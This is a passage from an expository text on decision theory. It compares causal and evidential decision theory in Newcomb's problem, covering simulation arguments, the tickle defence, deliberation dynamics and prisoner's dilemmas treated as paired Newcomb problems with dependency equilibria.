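The arrangements also differ in what would happen to the prediction if people began to decide in a new way. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents this with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, since a predictor might pick up signs of her theory in her eye movements, body language or neural activity. In the paper's diagram of Newcomb's problem, background factors such as age and education can influence her decision theory, her beliefs, the prediction and the choice. Her theory and beliefs also influence the choice, but there is no arrow between the prediction and the choice.

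To compare theories, Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to adopt one of them, perhaps through education, and asks how much people would then earn on average. He assumes that their beliefs about the game are correct and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. With M for the large prize and K for the small one, the averages are:

- Everyone follows CDT: K + M × P(S1 if everyone follows CDT)
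- Everyone follows EDT: M × P(S1 if everyone follows EDT)

CDT therefore earns more when:

P(S1 if everyone follows EDT) − P(S1 if everyone follows CDT) < K/M

EDT recommends one-boxing when J exceeds the same threshold. But J compares people who already choose differently, while Sjölander's difference measures how the forecasts would change if people changed their theory.

Suppose a predictor predicts one-boxing for about half the population and is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so J is 0.8. If it uses only people's schooling, which adopting a new decision theory would not change, it will still predict one-boxing for about half of them. Average earnings are then $501,000 if everyone follows CDT and $500,000 if everyone follows EDT. If it detects the theory itself and remains 90% accurate, the averages are $101,000 and $900,000. The two predictors could have had identical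 joint tables of predictions and choices before everyone adopted the same theory.

The arrow also affects whether reciprocity would last. In the example with 800 and 200 players, suppose the predictor bases its forecasts on each group's old frequencies, and everyone then adopts CDT. It would still predict one-boxing 780 times, but nobody would take one box. A predictor that simulated the players would instead predict two-boxing for all of them.

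A two-boxer can accept this analysis and still take both boxes. Sjölander ranks theories by what people would earn if they adopted each theory before the predictor examined them. Even with the arrow in place, CDT recommends taking both boxes because the choice does not influence the prediction.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would change what CDT recommends. To be right about 99.99% of people, it would have to predict even those whose choice might depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks. He thinks only a detailed simulation of their thoughts and surroundings could do this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues similarly in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a reliable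 predictor would effectively need a copy of her.

Neal then assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view the simulation is conscious and has the same kinds of thoughts as the real agent, so while she deliberates she cannot tell which of the two she is. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, CDT favours one box by:

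0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The influence is ordinary forward causation, because the simulated decision comes before the filling of the box.

Neal calculates that EDT gives one-boxing an advantage of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. He relies on a strong form of the ideal predictor assumption, in which the simulation matches the real agent's choice with probability R, and the real agent matches the simulation's choice with the same probability, whichever option is taken. This combines reciprocity with equal accuracy, so for a fallible predictor it requires the two options to be equally likely. His conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption, because the CDT calculation does not use R, and EDT would favour one box even with unequal accuracies, unless nearly every forecast were wrong.

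The conclusion doesn't depend much on the probability of one half either, because CDT favours one box whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation exceeds K/(M + K), or about 0.1%. A long-running dispute over such probabilities therefore matters less here. With the coin-tossing predictor of Cooper and colleagues, the agent might be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. Some philosophers would keep the probability of tails at one half and split it equally between the last two possibilities, which gives the simulation 1/4. Others would give each possibility 1/3. CDT favours one box by about $249,000 on the first view and $333,000 on the second.

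The assumptions about minds and motives matter more. Neal accepts that if a simulation could lack consciousness, the agent would know she was not a simulation, and he would then advise taking both boxes. He also accepts that a simulated agent who cared nothing for the real one would have no reason to fill the real box. He finds such indifference bizarre in someone who shares the real agent's thoughts and, for all she knows, is the real agent. That is persuasive, but concern for another person's winnings is still an addition to the usual story. The agent's doubt about whether the predictor has filled the boxes yet is another addition, and Neal acknowledges that some would say it breaks the rules of the problem.

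The claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation is easier to challenge, because a predictor's accuracy depends on who actually plays. Aaronson's example shows only that some possible choosers would be very hard to predict without a copy. If 9,999 players in 10,000 had firm opinions about the problem and stuck to them, a questionnaire could achieve 99.99% accuracy. An agent who knew only the predictor's score therefore could not conclude that she might be a simulation. She would have better grounds for that conclusion if she also knew that the predictor was just as accurate about people who kept changing their minds.

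Even a good simulation need not always make the same choice as the real agent. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority, supposing that the real and simulated agents all take one box with the same probability. The agent's expected payoff is highest when that probability is about 0.99983. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, while the real agent gains $1,000 whenever she takes both. The expected advantage over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it shows that the agent should not treat the three simulated decisions and the real one as a single decision.

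Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can be reconciled in this way with every predictor. They suggest that an agent might regard the prediction as a possible version of herself even if nobody runs a simulation, because the prediction matches what she does. This is hard to believe when the predictor reads a gene, because nothing resembling her deliberation takes place. Their mathematical result is more general. If the probability of each forecast changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities of choosing each option, she can always assign probabilities to being one or other version of herself so that CDT endorses the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

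They also prove that no reasonable way of assigning those probabilities works for every predictor whose forecasts can change abruptly. Their guarantee doesn't cover a predictor that predicts the more likely act, because its forecast switches when the agent's probability of one-boxing crosses one half. Against such a predictor, an agent who took one box with probability 0.51 would always find the million, and would also take the extra $1,000 49% of the time.

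## Does the dependence survive the agent's own deliberation?

Prediction and choice can depend on each other symmetrically across a population and still be independent for one agent, given what she knows about herself. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires her to use her own probabilities, so she can use the population's figures only if what she knows about herself doesn't change them. She learns more about herself as she deliberates, because she notices which way she is leaning and why.

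### The observer's table and the agent's

Neal sets two requirements for a genuine Newcomb problem, one on the observer's probabilities and one on the agent's. The observer's records must show that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, with accuracy R. The agent must think that the predictor has probability R of being right if she takes one box, and the same probability if she takes two. She must still think this given everything she knows that might bear on how predictable she is, including where she lives, whether she has a headache and how her deliberation has gone so far.

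A game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal discusses, meets the first requirement better than the second. A predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. She asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant is. The student takes both boxes while her classmates nod, and the opaque box is empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger favour one-boxing and seem to mock her. But Neal points out that she could have worked out that the box was empty before she chose, because she knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both.

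The same thing happens in the earlier example of a predictor that predicts "two boxes" for every philosophy student and "one box" for everyone else. The predictor satisfies both equal accuracy and reciprocity for the observer. But a student who knows its method is certain that it predicted "two boxes" for her, so she knows it will be right if she takes both boxes and wrong if she takes one. Youden's index, J, is 0.8 for the observer but zero for her, so EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) both recommend that she take both boxes.

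The dependence can return if the student doesn't know what her peers think. Neal imagines that she has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard other philosophy students' views. Her choice is then good evidence of what they would do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But if she thinks her background makes her unlike them, her choice is poor evidence again.

Neal also calculates how much ignorance she needs. Suppose the predictor sorts people into two categories and is right 70% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers. A participant who doesn't know her category, or anything else relevant, should trust the 70% figure whichever option she takes. If she knows her category but has no idea how its members choose, the figure depends on the category's size. It stays at 70% if the two are equally large. If one contains 80% of the population, its members should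 think the predictor has about a 72% chance of being right about them, and members of the other about 63%. Private knowledge also changes the figure. In another of Neal's calculations, a participant with a trait that only one person in five shares should lower it to 56%.

These departures break Neal's second requirement, but they rarely change EDT's recommendation. In his most extreme case, a participant with definite opinions about both categories should give the predictor a 77% chance of being right if she takes one box and a 29% chance if she takes two. These chances add up to 1.06, and with the usual payoffs EDT recommends taking one box whenever the sum exceeds 1.001.

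### The tickle defence

The student's discovery suggests a general defence of EDT against cases such as the smoking lesion, where the theory seems to give bad advice. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jeffrey illustrates the idea with invented numbers in *Decision*. Smokers with the bad version of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of getting cancer. For those with the good version, the chances are 50% and 1%. A smoker who thinks she has a 30% chance of having the bad version then faces a 9.3% chance of cancer if she continues and a 2.5% chance if she quits.

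If she learned which version of the gene she had, however, her chance of cancer would be the same whether she continued or quit, at 20% with the bad version and 1% with the good one. The gene screens off smoking from cancer. She may not even need a test, if the gene works by producing a craving, or "tickle", that she can feel. The craving is already evidence that she has the bad version, and lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to quit.

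Ellery Eells extended this argument to all cases of this kind, including Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Eells assumed a common cause could influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. Jeffrey once made a similar argument based on the agent's beliefs and desires at the end of deliberation. If they are right, P(S1 | A1) and P(S1 | A2) become equal for a sufficiently reflective agent, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

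Neal thinks the argument overlooks that a common cause could affect people's choices through their decision rule. Everyone who faces Newcomb's problem knows how it works and wants the money, so people who choose differently must differ in their decision rule or in how well they apply it. He imagines a lesion that causes cancer and also inclines people to accept CDT. Eells had excluded such cases because rational agents would all use the correct rule. Neal replies that people have argued carefully about Newcomb's problem for decades, and whichever side is wrong has persisted in its mistake. The objection is strong because an agent can know all her beliefs and desires without knowing which argument will persuade her.

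An agent who follows EDT may not want self-knowledge even when it is available. Pollock extended his story of the two gene variants with a test that would show a player which variant the predictor had seen. She would take both boxes after either result, so Pollock concluded that she should take both without the test. Suppose that half the population has each variant, that the predictor goes by the variant alone, and that 90% of each group choose as predicted. Under EDT, one-boxing without the test is worth $900,000, while taking the test and then both boxes is worth only $501,000 if agreeing to the test is no evidence about her genes. Under EDT she should therefore refuse a free test, and she would pay up to $399,000 to avoid one.

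Ahmed, whose reply Neal quotes, sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind after the test. The test stops the agent's choice from being evidence of what is in the box, so she faces a different problem afterwards. His reply is consistent, but it means the case for one-boxing holds only while she doesn't learn too much about herself.

### Deliberation that gets stuck

The tickle defence assumes that the agent gains self-knowledge in time for it to affect her choice. Huttegger describes how Brian Skyrms tested this assumption by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. Let z be the agent's probability that she will end up taking one box. This probability rises while EDT favours one box and falls while EDT favours two. To represent the defence, Skyrms supposed that J shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

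Suppose, for example, that J = 3.2 × z × (1 − z), so that J is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided and zero when she is certain of either option. EDT favours one box as long as J is above 0.001, so an undecided agent becomes steadily more inclined to take one box until z reaches about 0.9997, where J equals 0.001 and the options are equally good. EDT would favour two boxes if z rose further and one box if it fell, so z would return to this value in either case. She remains almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of taking both only if she was nearly certain of it from the start.

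Eells answered by giving the agent a sense of urgency that would drive her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this builds a new preference into deliberation, so the result is no longer plain EDT. In Skyrms's model, J depends only on z, so J stops changing when z does. Huttegger's own model lets the two change separately. The agent keeps examining her motives even when the options are tied, because she may still learn something, and J continues to fall. She may lean towards one box at first, but once J drops below the threshold, which is above zero, she changes her mind and becomes certain that she will take both.

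This removes Skyrms's trap, but only by assuming that reflection will uncover nearly everything the predictor used. Huttegger accepts that it won't if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she can find out. He says such an agent does not act with "integrity", because something besides her beliefs, her desires and the rule she endorses influences what she does. Yet Neal's second requirement is that nothing the agent learns while deliberating should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. So in any Newcomb problem in Neal's sense, reflection fails to do what Huttegger's model requires.

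Lewis had made a related complaint. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger prefers to compare the theories at their best, when agents can supply everything the theories need. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help an ordinary player who wants to know whether her choice is evidence about the box.

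Frank Ramsey held the stronger view that an agent's present choice is never evidence, for her, about anything in the past. An observer could treat her choice as evidence of the forecast, and so could she the next day, but she could not while choosing. If Ramsey was right, the probabilities she assigns to an earlier forecast while choosing would not depend on her choice, however good the predictor's record. Huttegger limits the claim to agents who act with integrity.

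### Slips between choosing and acting

People sometimes decide on one thing and do another. The tickle defence makes the contents of the box independent of what the agent chooses, but EDT evaluates what she does. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, states the further condition that the defence needs, which he calls symmetric fallibility. Despite its name, it does not concern the predictor's accuracy. It requires the agent's two kinds of slip to be equally probable, given her beliefs and desires, when the box is full:

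P(chooses one, takes two, box full) = P(chooses two, takes one, box full)

The same must hold when the box is empty. This condition resembles reciprocity, which with two options requires the predictor's two kinds of error to be equally common. But a predictor could meet either condition without the other.

The dependence can remain even with complete knowledge of the agent's motives, if the predictor can also foresee her slips. Suppose that she expects the box to be full on 500 of 1,000 occasions, and that she would choose one box on half of the full occasions and half of the empty ones. Her choice is then independent of the contents, but what she actually takes may not be. When the box is full, her only slips are to take one box on 25 of the 250 occasions when she chooses two. When it is empty, her only slips are to take two boxes on 25 of the 250 occasions when she chooses one. She therefore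 takes one box 275 times when it is full and 225 times when it is empty. The chance of a full box is 55% if she takes one and 45% if she takes two, so EDT values one box at $550,000 and two at $451,000.

Eells and Elliott Sober defended the condition by arguing that decision theory is of little use to an agent who expects her slips to make her act match the contents whatever she decides. Armendt agrees about this extreme case but points out that slips can be lopsided without making either act inevitable. In the example, the agent does what she chose 95% of the time, so good advice is still useful to her. Armendt's own case, which comes from Bas van Fraassen, involves two prisoners who reason alike and whose slips also tend to coincide.

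### Can she predict her own choice?

In all these models, the agent has a probability for her own choice. Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that she should not have one while she is deliberating. Suppose she prefers two boxes to one, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes both. At any price below $100, she gains by buying the bet and taking both boxes, so her fair price is $100. If fair prices measure degrees of belief, she is certain that she will take both. But then taking one box is not a real possibility for her, and a theory of choice has no option left to rule out. Levi's objection is that such probabilities would be useless for deciding, not that they would be incoherent.

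Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that an agent may be willing to accept a bet together with the act it is about, but not the bet by itself. Levi replied that an agent who considers the bet by itself is in a different situation, in which she is predicting what she will do rather than deciding.

Under Levi's thesis, the agent could not check reciprocity. He takes Newcomb's problem to give accuracy by prediction, P(A | S). To get from there to accuracy by choice, P(S | A), she needs probabilities for the forecasts, but these would also give her probabilities for her own acts, which the thesis rules out. If she starts from accuracy by choice, as Neal does, she can do EDT's calculation but cannot obtain accuracy by prediction. Even knowing only that 90% of each kind of forecast comes true would commit her to a probability between 10% and 90% of taking one box.

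Jeffrey reached a related difficulty without denying that agents can have such probabilities. He noticed that a Newcomb problem gives the agent too much information if it fixes both how well choices indicate forecasts and how well forecasts indicate choices. Together, these figures fix the probability of her choice. Under reciprocity, with r1 and r2 as the shared accuracies for one box and two, the predictor's two kinds of error are equally common, so:

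P(A1) / P(A2) = (1 − r2) / (1 − r1)

If both accuracies are 0.9, the agent must think she is equally likely to take either option. If they are 0.9 and 0.7, she must think the odds are three to one that she will take one box. But deliberation is supposed to end in a decision, and she cannot become surer of her choice without giving up one of the accuracy figures. Jeffrey concluded that Newcomb problems look ill posed as decision problems.

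In an ordinary decision, as he describes it, the probability of each state given each act stays fixed while the agent makes up her mind, but the probability of each act given each state changes. If a predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, reciprocity therefore holds only while she is evenly undecided. Once she is 90% sure she will take one box, she should think that a forecast of one box has a 99% chance of coming true and a forecast of two boxes only a 50% chance. The change comes entirely from her opinion about what she will do, since the predictor's skill stays the same.

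In *Levi on causal decision theory*, Joyce (2002) rejects Levi's thesis. He argues that it relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that CDT does not require an agent to predict her own acts. He also thinks that an agent must be able to form beliefs about her decisions, because she cannot see herself as entirely free to do something unless she believes that deciding to do it will make it happen. These beliefs are self-fulfilling, and they help to explain how the act comes about but not to justify it.

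The complaint about measurement is persuasive. A bet on one's own act is also a reward for doing it, so the price shows what the agent would do if she held the bet, not what she expected to do before the offer. Joyce's claim about CDT is clearly true of Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the forecast. It is less clear where neither option dominates, because applying CDT then requires a probability for the forecast. If accuracy by choice is 0.9, an agent who assigns probability 0.5 to a forecast of one box must also assign 0.5 to taking one box. If beliefs about one's own acts are self-fulfilling, P(A | S) depends on the agent's current resolve as much as on the predictor's skill.

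Reciprocity can last throughout deliberation if the accuracies and J are allowed to change. Jeffrey offers a model in which the choice and the forecast are separate draws from one urn, which contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The predictor here draws from the agent's own disposition, so her joint probability table for choice and forecast stays symmetric whatever she believes about the urn. If she initially considers every proportion equally likely, both accuracies are 2/3 for each option, and J is 1/3.

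As the agent deliberates, she becomes surer of what the urn contains. In Jeffrey's example, her probability density for the share x of two-box tickets becomes proportional to x raised to the power t, where t grows with time. J is then 1/(t + 3), so the dependence that favoured one-boxing almost disappears, even though the table remains perfectly symmetric. When t reaches 997, J has fallen to 0.001 and she is 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes. After that, EDT recommends taking both. The same happens if her opinion moves towards one-boxing, so EDT recommends taking both boxes even when she is almost sure that she will take one.

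### Choosing by lot

An agent who chooses at random by drawing from an urn knows exactly what the urn contains, because she filled it. Nozick excluded such agents by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise. Neal finds this arbitrary, and compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty if she uses logarithms while deliberating. But he concedes that randomising can violate his second requirement.

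Suppose half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly and forecasts each player's more likely act. It is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, and its forecasts come true 80% of the time, so equal accuracy and reciprocity both hold. But a player who has settled on taking one box with probability 0.8 knows that the forecast was "one box". That forecast is certain to be right if her randomising device selects one box and certain to be wrong if it selects two, so its accuracy is 0.8 only on average across the two cases.

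Neal suggests the weaker requirement that nothing such agents know should change the overall probability of a correct forecast. This player meets that requirement, but EDT's recommendation depends on the accuracy for each choice, and for her J is zero. If her device selected one box and she stopped to reconsider, EDT would recommend taking both.

The "perfect" predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* does not forecast the likelier act, but forecasts one-boxing with the agent's own probability, p. If the forecast and the act are separate draws, both are "one box" with probability p² and both are "two boxes" with probability (1 − p)². The forecast therefore matches the act with probability:

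p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, for example, the prediction matches the agent's act with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68. Reciprocity holds for an agent who knows her own policy, since P(S1 | A1) and P(A1 | S1) both equal p. But the probability of a full box is also p if she takes two boxes, so her act is no evidence about the contents.

Her policy, however, is still excellent evidence, because a higher p makes a full box more likely. EDT recommends setting p to 1 and CDT recommends setting it to 0, as Neal notes of a similar predictor that Aaronson described. But once she has adopted a policy with p strictly between 0 and 1 and reconsiders her act, the two theories agree about what she should do.

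The forecast need not follow the policy in a straight line. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Dorothea and her twin, Theodora, have robbed a bank, and that each must decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea believes that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent with probability F(p). In one version Theodora resembles her but is more indecisive, and continues to randomise even when Dorothea is certain:

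F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

In another version a drug gives Dorothea a 20% chance of choosing at random, so she stays silent with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and her silence counts only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea thinks that the chance of this equals her own drugged chance of silence, so the probability on each occasion is the square root:

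F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

| Dorothea's p | Theodora, indecisive version | Theodora, drug version (each occasion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

If the twins' acts are separate draws, reciprocity in the indecisive version requires F(p) to equal p, which happens only when p is one half. The gap between F(p) and p is tiny when p is near one half and widens towards the extremes. No single accuracy figure could describe this relationship, because the effect of a change in policy depends on Dorothea's starting policy. A small increase in p raises Theodora's probability by almost the same amount when p is near one half, but hardly at all when p is near certainty.

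The curve can also change which policy is best. If the first formula gave the probability that Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box, an agent would do best on average by taking only that box with a probability of about 0.99975. Keeping a slight chance of taking both boxes barely affects the forecast and sometimes earns her the extra $1,000.

### When the agent learns the forecast

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the forecast before she acts and make her choice depend on it. With two options, she can respond in four ways without randomising.

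| How she responds | A forecast of one box would be | A forecast of two boxes would be |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | right | wrong |
| Always takes both | wrong | right |
| Takes one if the box is full, both if it is empty | right | right |
| Takes both if the box is full, one if it is empty | wrong | wrong |

Neal uses the last two cases to argue that the transparent version is not entirely coherent. An agent who always does what the predictor forecasts makes every predictor infallible, even one that tosses a coin. The joint table then contains no errors and satisfies reciprocity, but only because the forecast influences the choice. If she always does the opposite, no forecast can be right, however much information the predictor has about her. If 5% of players do this, a predictor that must reveal its forecasts cannot be right about more than 95% of all players.

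The philosophy student who deduces that the opaque box is empty is in the same position as someone who can see inside it. She could prove Cassandra wrong by taking only that box, but this would cost her $1,000. If the box were full, she could prove Cassandra wrong by taking both boxes, and she would gain an extra $1,000. If players can see the contents and take all the money, a predictor can be right only by leaving the opaque box empty every time.

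## What changes when two agents predict each other?

When two agents predict each other, each agent's act replaces the forecast in the other's problem. Reciprocity then means that the two acts are equally good guides to each other. Whether it holds depends on how alike the agents are, and both have to choose from the same joint table.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argued that the two are the same problem.

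In Lewis's version, each player may take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each receives $1,000,000 only if the other leaves the $1,000 in their own box. Neither player can affect the other's choice. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice replacing the prediction.

Lewis argued in several steps that a partner can serve as a predictor. The forecast can come after the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Nobody has to form a belief about what the agent will do. Her million need only depend on some process whose outcome would be evidence of her choice. Simulating her is one such process, and the most readily available simulation of a person is another person in the same situation.

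Lewis's argument works even if the partner is a poor replica of the agent. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours leaving the thousand when the average of the agent's two accuracies, for taking it and for leaving it, exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis himself would take the thousand however alike the players were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. He used the result against people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too outlandish to teach anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

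José Luis Bermúdez raised the main objection in 2013. He argued that a partner's act can serve as a forecast only if the players are confident that they are reliable replicas of each other, but that neither can then take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently. Without those outcomes, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended Lewis against Bermúdez. Lewis's low threshold answers most of the objection, because players who match only 60% of the time still face the conflict between EDT and causal decision theory (CDT), and they act differently in 40% of their games. The objection remains strong when a match is nearly certain, but it then applies equally to Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor.

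Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, held the more limited view that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and others are not. The difference depends on why the players expect to match. If each player independently defects 99% of the time, they match in about 98% of games, but Youden's index, J, is zero and EDT recommends defecting. Lewis knew of such cases but was willing to call them versions of Newcomb's problem, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

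### Interchangeable players

Symmetric dependence is natural when nothing distinguishes the players. Suppose researchers recruit pairs from one population and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair to call Ann and which to call Bob. "Ann cooperates and Bob defects" then has the same probability as "Ann defects and Bob cooperates". The joint probability table is symmetric about its diagonal for any number of options, so reciprocity, unlike equal accuracy, follows without any assumption about how well the players predict each other.

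Reciprocity can fail when one player reasons better than the other. Suppose Ann and Bob consider the same argument for cooperating, in a form that varies a little from game to game. Ann accepts it half the time. Bob is more careful and usually finds a flaw she misses.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Ann defects | 20 | 480 | 500 |
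| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An argument that persuades Bob nearly always persuades Ann, so Ann cooperates in 90% of the games in which Bob does. But Bob cooperates in only 36% of the games in which Ann does.

A difference in predictive skill can matter even if the table is symmetric. Suppose Bob can foresee Ann's act without error and usually copies it. If he copied it every time, the table would contain no mismatches, and Ann would face a Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor. Bob would not face one, because by the time he acts he already knows what Ann will do, like a player who can see into the opaque box. His own act therefore gives him no further evidence about hers, and under EDT he should defect.

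### The accuracy at which EDT cooperates

A common version of the prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, and d the probability that the other defects if she does. EDT values the two acts as follows:

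- Cooperating: 3 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 3c
- Defecting: 5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

EDT therefore recommends cooperating when 3c + 4d > 5. Under equal accuracy, c and d both equal R, so the condition becomes 7R > 5, or R > 5/7, which is about 0.714. When R is 0.75, cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2. When R is 0.7, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting is worth 2.2.

This threshold is far above Lewis's 0.5005 because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the value of the other player's cooperation. The gain is also 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector, whereas in Lewis's game it is always $1,000. As a result, the average of the two accuracies no longer determines what EDT recommends. If c is 1 and d is 0.45, the average is 0.725, which is above 5/7, but EDT recommends defecting because it is worth 3.2 and cooperating is worth 3. If c is 0.45 and d is 1,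 the average is the same, but EDT recommends cooperating because it is worth 1.35 and defecting is worth 1.

Without reciprocity, EDT can give the two players opposite advice. In the games between Ann and Bob, cooperating is worth 1.08 to Ann and defecting 1.16, so she should defect. Cooperating is worth 2.7 to Bob and defecting 2.6, so he should cooperate. But if both always followed this advice, Ann would defect and Bob would cooperate every time, and the table used to calculate these values would no longer describe them. To advise both players, an analyst needs a table that remains accurate when they follow the advice.

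### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) defines such a table. A joint distribution over the players' acts is a dependency equilibrium if every act a player does with positive probability has the highest expected payoff available to her, given what each act indicates about the others' acts. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, the players act independently, and each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the acts to be correlated, for example because the players follow signals from a shared random device. But a player who considers deviating from her signal still assumes that deviating would be no evidence about what the others do. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

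Spohn used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting 3 − 2d. A player who sometimes does each must find them equally good, which requires c + d = 3/2, or a J of exactly one half. One family of solutions has a simple form. If x is the probability that each player cooperates, the entries are:

- Both cooperate: x(1 + x)/2
- Ann alone cooperates, or Bob alone: x(1 − x)/2 each
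- Both defect: (1 − x)(2 − x)/2

| x | Both cooperate | Ann alone | Bob alone | Both defect | c | d | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 2 |

Every table in this family is symmetric, so reciprocity holds wherever both accuracies exist. A second family has asymmetric tables, although the game itself is symmetric. *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025) gives formulas for both families. At one end of the second family, three outcomes each have probability 1/3: both cooperate, both defect, and Bob alone cooperates. If Ann cooperates, Bob is certain to cooperate, but if Bob cooperates, Ann does so only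 half the time. Whichever act each player chooses, Ann expects 2 and Bob expects 1. A dependency equilibrium therefore neither assumes nor guarantees reciprocity, and requires only that the players reason from the same table.

Spohn contrasts his concept with the "mirror principle", according to which people in the same situation act alike. Players who accept the principle expect to make the same choice, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they cooperate. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, since mutual defection also satisfies the principle. The principle is also hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

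His own concept does not rule out mutual defection either, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. He also proves that any pair of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like its outcome at least as much as that of some Nash equilibrium. The concept thus allows rational players to cooperate, as he intended, but does not require them to.

Mutual dependence also looks like a causal loop, in which Ann's act influences Bob's and Bob's influences Ann's. Spohn answers that the players' decision situations, meaning their beliefs, desires and intentions, may have a common cause. His other paper *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* keeps the players' actions causally independent and gives up only the independence of their decisions. He adds that the players are free to break the link between their decisions, and that they defect if they do. A causal decision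 theorist will ask why they should not break it, since defecting gains a player one more unit whatever the other does.

### Options that nobody takes

When both players are certain to cooperate, d is undefined, because it is a probability given an act that never happens. The same problem arises whenever all rational players choose the same act, whichever act that is, because the other act then has probability zero among them. EDT cannot compare the two acts without a conditional probability that the joint table does not contain and reciprocity does not determine.

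*Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* considers three ways to handle an act with probability zero. The first gives the act an infinitesimal probability. The second uses Popper measures, which take conditional probabilities as basic and so can define them even when the condition has probability zero. The third uses limits. Spohn prefers Popper measures but adopts limits because game theorists are more used to them. A distribution is then a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions without zeros approaches it and, in the limit, the acts that keep a positive probability are at least as good as the alternatives.

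For mutual cooperation, one table in such a sequence could give mutual defection a probability of 0.01 and each mismatch 0.0001. A defector's partner then defects 99% of the time, so defecting is worth about 1.02, while cooperating is worth about 2. Later tables can use ever smaller probabilities and still keep cooperation ahead.

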